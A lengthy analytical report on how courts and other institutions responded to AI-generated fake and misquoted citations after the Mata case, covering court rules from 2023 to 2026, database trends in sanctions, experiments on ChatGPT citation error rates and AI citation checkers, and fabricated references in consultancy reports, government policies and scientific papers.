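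Changes in training are harder to trace because nobody has to announce them. Schwartz's firm bought its course within weeks, and judges at the conference Starr attended were hearing about hallucinations before *Mata* was famous. In an American Bar Association survey in early 2024, just over half of the 29 law schools that replied offered classes on AI. Schools with such classes were probably more likely to reply, and the classes may not teach students to read every case they cite. In 2025 Case Western Reserve University began requiring all its first-year law students to earn a certificate in legal AI.

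In June 2025 the High Court in England decided two cases together, usually known as *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. Of the 45 authorities cited in the second case, 18 did not exist, and many of the real ones lacked the quoted words or did not support the argument. Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources. English regulators had already published guidance saying so, but she concluded that guidance alone was not enough. She called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. She also listed the possible penalties, from public criticism to prosecution for contempt. The duty to check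 was old, but she added pressure on managers, whom most of the American orders did not address.

### Bans, disclosure and human checking

American judges who wanted a specific rule had three main designs to choose from.

A ban is the simplest and rarest rule. The federal judges of western North Carolina required every brief to include a certificate that AI had not helped prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. If everyone obeyed, a ban would prevent every kind of AI error in a brief, including kinds nobody has seen yet. But judges can't easily detect a violation unless the brief contains a mistake. A ban also takes a tool away from people who can't afford a lawyer, as Daniel Linna of Northwestern University objected. It may also be unclear whether a ban covers AI tools built for legal aid.

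Under a disclosure rule, lawyers may use AI if they tell the court. Judge Leslie Kobayashi in Hawaii required them to name the tool, and Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires disclosure whenever a party uses generative AI to prepare a filing (Yeary, 2026). Disclosure shows judges and opponents which filings to check, but it does not by itself make anyone check a citation. It also depends on lawyers admitting that they used AI. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade told Bloomberg Law that he had received no disclosures in the months since his order, but he believed that lawyers were complying. The lack of disclosures could mean that lawyers were avoiding AI or that they were using it without telling the court.

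The third design requires a lawyer to certify that a human has checked the AI's work. It most directly addresses the failure in *Mata*, where nobody had read the cases. Many courts combine it with disclosure, as Kobayashi did and as the Shawnee County Courts did in Kansas. The Kansas courts' *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) requires a notice on the first page and a check using print reporters, traditional databases or other reliable means.

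These rules also differ over who must do the checking. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California required lead trial counsel to do it personally. The AI researcher and lawyer Maura Grossman objected that in large cases the lead lawyer is rarely the person who checks citations. One federal judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate, even if nobody used AI. This would have forced Schwartz to put his name to the *Mata* brief, but it also means more paperwork for thousands of lawyers who have done nothing wrong.

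Outright bans on AI never became common in courts. In mid-2026, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a searchable collection kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, listed 5 court rules and decisions that prohibited AI, 145 that required disclosure or verification, and 357 that urged caution. The collection mixes standing rules with rulings in single cases, so these numbers don't measure how many courts have each type of rule.

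### Do lawyers need a rule about AI?

The Fifth Circuit, which Elrod leads, was the first federal appeals court to propose a rule about AI. The draft in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* would have required anyone who used generative AI to certify that all the generated text had been reviewed, "including all citations and legal analysis". The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 after receiving 13 comments, many from people who called it redundant.

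The dates in the court's later account are inconsistent. Elrod wrote in 2026 that the court appointed its AI subcommittee in spring 2024 and that the subcommittee then developed the rule. But she dated the notice of the proposed rule to January 4, 2024, and Bloomberg Law had reported the proposal on November 28, 2023, so the rule must have been drafted in 2023. January 4 was probably the deadline for comments, and spring 2024 fits the period when the court was considering them. On the corrected dates, the court drafted a rule about six months after the news about *Mata* and abandoned it about six months later.

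Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his standing order after almost a year because he had come to see it as unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, had argued against such orders from the start, with Grossman and Daniel Brown. They thought the orders duplicated existing duties, confused lawyers and discouraged useful technology. Grimm also objected that a judge who writes an order alone gets no warning about its flaws, and that a lawyer who appears before several judges may have to follow a different order for each. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas noticed that some orders confused generative AI with AI in general, which includes ordinary search tools, and he thought judges probably shouldn't issue orders they didn't understand.

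Judges who issued orders rarely claimed that the old rules left a gap. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that lawyers kept trying to avoid sanctions by saying they hadn't known AI could produce false information. He saw his order as a way to teach them, as well as people representing themselves, who may never have heard of Rule 11. Starr said he could already sanction lawyers after a violation, but he wanted to prevent it.

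The argument for using orders to educate lawyers was strongest in 2023, and Starr himself expected his order to be useful for only a limited time. Fuentes was right to withdraw his if *Mata* had taught everyone the lesson by 2024, but some lawyers still had not learned it. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, sanctioned a lawyer who explained that she had "mistakenly assumed that ChatGPT's output was accurate", according to Colorado Politics (2026). A standing order might not have prevented her mistake, because lawyers learn from an order only if they read it, and those who don't read the cases they cite may not check the judge's website for orders.

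The stronger argument for a new rule, which the judges in this debate hardly mentioned, concerns proof of bad faith. Castel needed such proof and found it in the lawyers' lies. Under his circuit's test, a lawyer who filed the same brief out of pure carelessness and confessed at once might have escaped a penalty. Other courts can already punish careless lawyers. The Tenth Circuit called the lawyer in its case reckless and ordered her to pay $1,000 toward her opponent's costs. But where courts must find bad faith, a rule making the signer answerable for each citation would add something the general duty lacks.

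### The rules of 2026

Some courts kept adding rules despite the Fifth Circuit's decision. Martinson (2025) reported new certification requirements from judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. In September 2025 Starr's own district began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. In 2026 several states and a federal appeals court went further and adopted rules that cover everyone who files in their courts.

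Florida's rule came first among those with a clear text. Several local courts there, including Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026), had written their own AI orders. On May 28 the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced them with a single sentence. Since June 15, anyone who signs a court filing in the state, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred local courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use, though they may still warn people about the risks.

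The Florida sentence does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. National rulemakers have found that question hard, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists it among the reasons their project has stalled. The Florida sentence is also stricter than another part of the same rule, where signers vouch for the grounds of their argument only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The new sentence has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who cites a fake case is in breach even if they sincerely believed it was real.

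New York's new AI rule, Part 161, requires people who use AI for court papers to understand its limits and make sure that their filings are accurate and free of fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). Connecticut's state judges extended the duty to facts by requiring filers to independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

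Proposals in Texas and California were still pending in October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval in June to a rule under which signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California wants to amend its rule on candor to the courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

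The Tenth Circuit then adopted a rule on AI, which the Fifth had declined to do. It had already dealt with misuse of AI under its existing powers, both in the $1,000 case and in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), where it rejected a self-represented woman's appeal and added that it would have dismissed the appeal anyway as a sanction for her misuse of generative AI. It opened a proposed rule for comment on September 18, 2026, and published the final version on November 20, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If a filing breaks the rule, the court can strike it, treat the affected argument as waived, dismiss the appeal or impose a financial penalty.

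The court's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, agreed with the Fifth Circuit that lawyers already had a duty to check, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, his reason was that the court kept seeing filings that ignored the duty. He has a point, but lawyers who ignore one duty may ignore another. The certificate will help only if signing it prompts some of them to check, or if the new penalties deter them more than the old ones did.

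### What the wording covers

A rule written after *Mata* could easily cover only invented cases, and by 2026 such a rule would have missed much of the problem. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The table compares the wording of the main rules with three kinds of error.

| Rule or advice | Invented case | False quotation from a real case | Wrong account of a real case's holding |
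|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's order, May 2023 | Yes | Yes, if AI wrote it | Unclear |
| Fifth Circuit proposal, November 2023 (dropped) | Yes | Yes, if AI wrote it | Yes, if AI wrote it |
| ABA Opinion 512, July 2024 (advice) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Florida, May 2026 | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| New York Part 161, 2026 | Yes | Yes, as an inaccuracy | Yes, as an inaccuracy |
| Texas proposal, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "fabricated" |
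| California proposal, 2026 | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Tenth Circuit, in force 2027 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The uncertain entries depend on the wording of the rules. Florida's judges could read "accurately cited" narrowly, to mean that a case's name, volume and page number are right, or broadly, to mean that the case also supports the sentence it follows. The Texas wording mentions holdings, but a lawyer who overstates a real holding could argue that they misread it and didn't fabricate anything. The Tenth Circuit's proposal covered legal analysis as well as citations and quotations, while Henderson's summary of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations.

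None of these rules is limited to invented cases, so the courts addressed more than the failure that made headlines. But some of the rules are less clear than the duty they reinforce. In the $1,000 case, decided under existing law, Judge Harris Hartz described an attorney's fundamental duty as confirming that all cited cases exist and support the propositions they are cited for. That duty covers all three columns of the table. A lawyer who treats a new certificate as a complete checklist could check less than Hartz already required.

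Rules also become outdated when they depend on a particular tool. Starr sent lawyers to traditional databases because in 2023 these seemed a safe alternative to ChatGPT. The database companies have since added generative AI. Demir cites an evaluation published in 2025 in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. He also cites a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A lawyer could now consult a trusted database, believe that this satisfies an order like Starr's, and still copy a hallucination into a brief. Florida's sentence would cover that error if judges read "accurately cited" in the broad sense.

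## Did lawyers stop filing invented citations?

More than three years after *Mata*, American lawyers were still citing invented cases, and courts ruled on more AI errors by lawyers in 2026 than in any earlier year. More encouragingly, the number of rulings worldwide fell from quarter to quarter during 2026. Both trends come from the database that Damien Charlotin started in April 2025, so their meaning depends on how he finds cases and what he counts.

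### What an entry is

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal, not a brief. Charlotin includes a decision if the judge discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out bare accusations, with a few exceptions he calls judgment calls. The material is usually an invented case, but it can also be a false quotation, a wrong account of a real case, or an invented statute or exhibit. The database omits fake citations that nobody notices or that the judge ignores.

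Many entries involve no punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed Charlotin's downloadable file and found 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries included a professional sanction, and only 158 included a sum of money. Others ended in a warning or an order to explain.

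Charlotin's total had reached 2,334 cases when Robert interviewed him in November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings, and he covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get. A few people find many of the cases. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, he credited 12 to one contributor, Jesse Schaefer. If Schaefer took a month off, the number of new entries could drop even if lawyers filed just as many invented citations.

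There is no total for AI-assisted briefs, so nobody can turn the count of rulings into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and 587 entries is a small number for a country with more than a million lawyers. But it is a minimum, and some errors go uncaught until late in a case. The entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026, lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI, and the appeals court reversed the judgment.

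### A yearly rise and a quarterly fall

The left half of the table shows Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers, and the right half shows the worldwide figures Robert reported, which include self-represented litigants.

| US lawyers, by year | Entries | Everyone worldwide, by quarter of 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | First | 462 |
| 2024 | 14 | Second | 435 |
| 2025 | 207 | Third | 376 |
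| 2026, to October 12 | 361 | Fourth, to late November | 117 |

The two trends are compatible because rulings were much more frequent in 2026 than before, and then began to decline. There were 1,273 decisions in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 944 in all earlier years combined. The jump in American lawyers' entries from 14 to 207 probably exaggerates how fast the problem grew, because Charlotin could catch most of the 2025 decisions as they came out but had to search for older ones.

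A real quarterly fall is plausible, but late additions could erase much of it, because Charlotin keeps adding decisions after a quarter has ended. In late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Eleven months later it held 944 from before 2026, about a third more, assuming that the quarterly figures go by decision date. The third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23 percent to match the first quarter's current figure. The first quarter will probably grow too, though by less, and Charlotin may find cases faster now than he did in 2025, which would leave fewer to add late.

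Court decisions also come well after the briefs they concern. In one Delaware case, a lawyer filed a brief with false quotations in January 2026 and the court sanctioned him in November. Third-quarter rulings therefore partly reflect how people worked the previous winter and spring, and any improvement since the summer would barely show yet.

### Penalties, warnings and more use

Harsher sanctions are the most obvious reason lawyers might have become more careful, and penalties have grown. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. It also describes a court that ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practice. Most penalties are much smaller, with a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers' entries that mention money.

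There is little sign that lawyers' errors are falling faster than those of self-represented litigants, who have no license to lose. Lawyers' errors should fall faster if fear of sanctions is driving the decline. Lawyers made up 39 percent of all American entries by October 2026, and 20 of the 50 newest entries worldwide in late May. Fifty entries is a small sample, and there might have been many more cases without the sanctions. Still, the number of lawyers caught rose along with the penalties, which is hard to reconcile with strong deterrence.

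Lawyers may also be learning from the sanctions to confess quickly, which saves the courts a great deal of trouble but doesn't prevent the error. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months over an AI-related error, and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they moved to correct the brief. Elrod similarly suggested in *Fletcher v. Experian* that a more forthcoming lawyer would have faced a lighter penalty.

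If Willison and Elrod are right about how far the *Mata* story spread, the lawyers in the newer cases knew the danger and filed anyway, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain those filings either. Some lawyers, in cases from New York, Kansas and New Mexico, have blamed a lack of time, which more news coverage of ChatGPT won't fix.

Courts have found that many self-represented litigants do not know AI can invent cases, and these litigants rarely have access to the commercial databases where lawyers check citations. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect them to do "a simple search on CanLII", a free national collection of court judgments, but the United States has no equally complete free service. Better public information could therefore still prevent errors by self-represented litigants, who commit most of them, even if lawyers have already heard the warning.

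Awareness can also raise the count. After *Mata*, opponents and law clerks knew to look for fake citations, and judges learned to suspect AI when they found one. In 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "Implied". Before 2023, a judge who could not find a case might have assumed a typing error and moved on.

More people are also using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. That is a rise of one-fifth, much smaller than the rise in entries for American lawyers, which by mid-October were already 74 percent above the 2025 total. But summer associates are a poor guide to the whole profession. Most of them already used AI a year earlier,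 and older lawyers may have taken it up later and faster. The survey also doesn't measure how much work each person gives to AI. Growth in use and better detection could together explain the yearly rise in entries even if each AI-assisted brief had become less likely to contain an invented citation.

Neither easily explains a fall, since both have presumably continued. That leaves better technology as a serious candidate, and Charlotin favors it.

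### What happened when researchers tested the models

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue." Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 prompts, which asked for documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. Each version had been the default in the free service, so these were the models a self-represented litigant was most likely to get.

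The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked all of them using Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case, or if its volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. One citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, for example, led to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count false quotations or real cases cited for claims those cases do not support, so the models' total error rates must have been higher.

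The early GPT-3.5 models, the kind behind *Mata*, invented around 25 percent of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23 percent. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57 percent, and the increase over GPT-4o is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

These rates make the risk for a whole document look smaller than it is. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document contained about 11 citations. With an error rate of *r* per citation, and assuming that errors occur independently, the chance that such a document contains at least one invented citation is:

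1 − (1 − *r*)¹¹

This gives 96 percent at the early rate, 53 percent at the GPT-5.1 rate and 13 percent at the best rate. Errors probably cluster in particular documents, so the true figures would be somewhat lower, but a lawyer who filed a GPT-5.1 draft without checking it would still be taking a large risk.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gave people more to check, and the cases were less famous. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. An experienced lawyer may notice an error about a landmark case without looking it up, but is unlikely to notice one about an obscure case.

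Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. That goes further than their experiment, which ended with GPT-5.1 and so did not cover the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models OpenAI released in 2026. It also included no models from Anthropic or Google and no research tools built for lawyers. Charlotin's figures started to fall after GPT-5.1 came out, so the newer models may well be responsible. The experiment does show that a newer model is not always safer, so Charlotin's explanation needs to be tested on the models people used in 2026.

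His own database can't provide that test. The tool is unidentified or only implied in 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. Where it is known, ChatGPT is the most common, but between 30 and 40 entries list a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, warned that using trusted legal technology companies does not remove the risk, in a ruling on a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Two of the 50 newest entries in late May 2026 listed Fastcase, the database that gave Schwartz too little access to federal cases in 2023, as a tool.

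Improved tools could also mean software that checks the citations in a brief that has already been written. Charlotin has built such a program, called PelAIkan, so he has an interest in technical solutions, though he may still be right. Liu's team tested how well AI can do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what cases had held, written by earlier AI models, and kept 390 of the 1,300 items for the test.

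OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of its alarms were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8 percent of the errors, but 76.1 percent of its alarms were correct. Neither could replace a lawyer who reads the cases, but both would have caught much of what went wrong in *Mata*, because most of the models were good at detecting invented cases. If lawyers have begun to run checks like these, invented cases would become rarer in court even if the models that write briefs had stopped improving.

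Such checks work less well for people without subscriptions. CourtListener did not contain 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A self-represented litigant who trusted Gemini might delete genuine citations from a brief.

### From fake cases to false quotations

If lawyers and their software mainly check whether a case exists, errors involving real cases will survive. Heather Hersh's brief in *Fletcher* contained such errors. She had filed it on behalf of a colleague whom a trial court had punished for suing without investigating his client's claims. Elrod's court listed 16 false quotations and 5 other misstatements in the brief, none of them an invented case. The brief attributed false quotations to well-known Supreme Court decisions and said an earlier appeals decision had reversed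 a sanction when it had affirmed it. One of the 16 quotations was attributed to the opposing side's brief and would have been a damaging concession if the opponents had written it.

Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and named several databases. The court reviewed the case summaries in those databases and found none of the false quotations. Two of the other sources she named were generative AI products. The judges concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had not checked it. Searching for the case names would not have revealed the false quotations, so the court had to read the decisions.

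The Delaware case was *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over who should advance the cost of legal fees. Its lawyer, Richard Rollo, headed an AI subcommittee, and his false quotations had survived his firm's policy and training. Will (2026) set out the sequence in a July order demanding an explanation, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. Rollo filed the brief on January 22. Five days later, his opponents reported fictitious citations, false quotations and misstated law. The next day, he filed the correction that removed only the quotation marks.

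One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision about a person who used company money for his own benefit. Rollo's corrected brief still cited it for a general principle about the financial interests of people who manage companies, which Will could not find in the decision. When the opponents pointed out such problems, Rollo insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, but Will answered that there was nothing to negotiate.

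Rollo had been running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that his firm had not approved for general use, according to Brinsa. He used it to draft and shorten arguments, then left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In November the court fined him personally but ordered no further training, because he had already completed a course on AI ethics, InternetUA reported. Will had written in July that a lawyer can't delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal or a program.

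Rollo's correction removed only the marks that made the errors easy to prove. A lawyer in Oregon did something similar in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, deleting the fake cases from a brief but leaving the legal claims they had supposedly established. The judge called it a coverup. The resulting $110,204 in penalties and fees was the largest sum for any American lawyer in the database by October 2026.

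In both *Fletcher* and *Leiske*, the side that filed the false quotations won the underlying point. Elrod's court had already set aside the sanctions against Hersh's colleague, and Will had ruled for Rollo's clients within days of the faulty correction. Lawyers who judge their methods by results could easily see no reason to change them after such cases unless somebody checks the quotations.

Lawyers have also had AI failures that no citation check could catch. Brinsa describes two cases that the Justice Department's ethics office summarized in 2026. In one, a federal prosecutor filed false quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake. In the other, a department attorney uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two that a court order protected.

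### More errors, or more visible ones?

Elrod's remark that errors about real cases now often replace fake cases fits *Fletcher*, but not yet the usual entry in Charlotin's data. Of the 50 newest entries in late May, 37 included an invented case, including 14 of the 20 that involved lawyers. Fourteen of the 50 had false quotations and 28 misstated real law, often alongside an invented case. Only 5 had a false quotation but no invented case.

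Misstatements were somewhat more common in this group than in the whole database, where they appeared in about 42 percent of matters by October. In a sample of 50, chance could account for much of the difference. Charlotin's labels have also changed. Some of the earliest entries have only a short free-text description, while later ones have counts for each kind of error, so an increase in the labels could simply mean he was recording more detail.

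Older kinds of error were there from the beginning. The database's entry for *Mata* lists one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law as well as ten fabrications. News stories and most lawyers focused on the fabrications. Lawyers also made citation errors before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues tested their software on briefs from that period and found more than ten genuine mistakes that the original lawyers had missed. A federal court discussed a made-up citation as early as 2009.

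Checking can also change the mix of errors without making any kind of error more common. Suppose that lawyers' drafts contain 80 invented cases and 20 false quotations, and that the lawyers run a checker that catches 80 percent of the invented cases and half of the false quotations, roughly as some of the weaker models did in Liu's test. They would then file 16 invented cases and 10 false quotations. False quotations would have risen from 20 percent of the errors to 38 percent, although their number had halved. To a judge who sees only the filed briefs, a new problem would seem to have replaced the old one.

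On present evidence, it is more likely that false quotations became easier to notice than that they replaced fake cases. Their absolute number may well have risen too, because people use AI more and court rulings don't show how many false quotations everybody missed. Better models could add to the problem if they cite real cases more reliably but still get the contents wrong, since a reader who finds that every case exists has less reason to check what the cases say.

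To settle the question, researchers would have to check a random sample of briefs instead of relying on the errors that courts happen to catch. They could sample briefs from each quarter since 2021, separate those by lawyers from those by self-represented litigants, and compare every citation, quotation and description of a case with the original opinion. They could then calculate the number of errors of each kind per thousand citations, using the briefs from before ChatGPT as a baseline. Liu's team has already collected suitable older briefs and written software that could do a first pass, although people would have to confirm the errors it flags. The main obstacles are cost and access, because the federal courts charge for each page of their electronic records and many opinions in free databases lack the page numbers needed to check a quotation. Researchers would also need to know which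 briefs involved AI and which tool was used, and in most cases only the people who wrote the briefs can tell them.

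## Did other professions learn from the lawyers' mistake?

Few other professions learned from the lawyers' mistake in time to avoid repeating it. By late 2026, newspapers, government departments and all four of the largest accounting and consulting firms had published invented or badly garbled references. Most of these errors came to light two to three years after *Mata* first made the news.

The published failures can't show how many organizations heard about the lawyers and started checking references, because nobody reports on a fake one that an editor caught. Science is a better test because researchers have measured the rate of invented references across millions of papers, and it was still rising when their data ended.

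### A newspaper, two consultancies and a government

On May 18, 2025, nearly two years after *Mata* was first widely reported, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a 64-page summer guide with a list of recommended books, more than half of which did not exist. A book blogger noticed the fake titles the next day. The list's freelance author, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI for research without checking the results, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*.

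King Features, the syndicate that sold the guide to the newspaper, already banned AI-generated material, and it fired Buscaglia. Nobody at the *Sun-Times* had reviewed the guide. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-generated summer guide printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the paper's owner said the company had wrongly assumed the syndicate would edit it. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* describes how the owner has since changed its policy. Licensed material must now state its origin, must not look like the newsroom's own work, and must go through a new standards team and the paper's editors. If the editors read it properly, they should catch human errors as well as AI ones, so the policy as written does more than guard against another AI failure, but it protects only one publisher's readers.

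Three months later, the *Australian Financial Review* asked the consulting firm Deloitte about four academic sources in a report for Australia's employment department. The report, which cost A$439,000, examined the computer system that enforces welfare conditions. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Paoli (2025) noted that the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, the kind of error for which American courts were already punishing lawyers.

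Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department on September 2. Its staff had asked AI tools to complete and format a list of sources and some draft citations. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, which may have introduced the false quotation. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

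Deloitte's chief executive in Australia gave a different account in an apology on October 14, writing that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. If people checked and missed the errors, they need a better way of checking, but if they skipped the check, more training is unlikely to help. The chief executive promised "appropriate actions" but did not describe them.

In October 2025, the month when Deloitte's refund made international news, KPMG published a global report on companies that use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Five accurately identified a real source, 28 seemed to refer to a real source but got the title or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero found that 12 of the 33 traceable citations fully supported the claims they accompanied, 7 partly supported them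 and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. For a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway, the report cited a 2019 press release that never mentions AI.

GPTZero sells software that detects fake citations, so it has an interest in finding them. But the *Financial Times* confirmed several of GPTZero's findings, and UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and London's transport authority disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. KPMG took its report down in 2026 while reviewing how it was produced. EY had withdrawn a report a month earlier. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes four more, published between 2024 and 2026. At least one of those presumably came out after Deloitte's refund, so even a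 direct competitor did not reliably learn from it.

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on April 10, 2026. It listed 67 sources, at least six of them fictitious. The news site News24 exposed the fictitious sources on April 25, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day. Two officials later admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department suspended them, promised rules on disclosure and validation, and appointed seven outside experts to examine the policy's evidence and references. Its most senior official also wanted stronger ways to verify AI-assisted work, rather than relying on staff to disclose it. The department plans to publish a new draft in January 2027.

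The country's immigration department had a similar problem with a white paper the Cabinet had approved. News24 found that 102 of the paper's 148 references were fake, allAfrica reported. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, somebody seems to have generated the list after the paper was written, because the text cites none of it. The department withdrew only the list and stood by the policy, but it also hired a law firm to review every policy document since November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, and that review could find errors nobody has reported.

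| Case | First wide report | Time after *Mata* became news | What changed | Precedent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sun-Times* reading list | May 2025 | 2 years | Editors review licensed content | Earlier AI errors in journalism, in Bauder's report |
| Deloitte, Australia | August 2025 | 2 years, 3 months | Partial refund; unspecified internal action | None in either letter |
| KPMG | 2026 | About 3 years | Report withdrawn; internal review | None in its reported reply |
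| South African AI policy | April 2026 | 2 years, 11 months | Planned disclosure and checking rules; expert panel | None in Moonstone's account of the hearing |

That these organizations didn't mention *Mata* is weak evidence that they had never heard of it, because a firm apologizing to a client has good reason not to bring up a famous case that should have warned it. Deloitte's training shows that its staff had been taught the general lesson about checking AI output, whether or not they had been taught about the lawyers.

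### An audit of 111 million references

Yin's team measured invented references in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The team extracted 111 million references and searched for each title in two large academic databases. This first search found 95.1 percent of the titles. For the rest, they removed items that were not academic works, corrected titles that their software had misread, and searched Google Scholar.

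Some references still had no match, but that did not prove they were fake, since authors misspell titles and cite obscure works. The team therefore used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the increase to AI. In simplified form:

invented references = all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT)

This method can't identify which references are fake, but it avoids accusing authors who only made a typing error. It assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed about as common as before. The increase was larger in the parts of arXiv where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the idea that AI caused it.

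| Collection | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that these trends continued from September to December. It is conservative in other respects. The researchers covered only part of the scientific literature and did not count real papers cited for claims that aren't in them. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, although those papers could have copied the same fake.

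SSRN had by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52. It includes work by legal scholars, who had more reason than most to know about *Mata*, but the published rate combines law with the other subjects.

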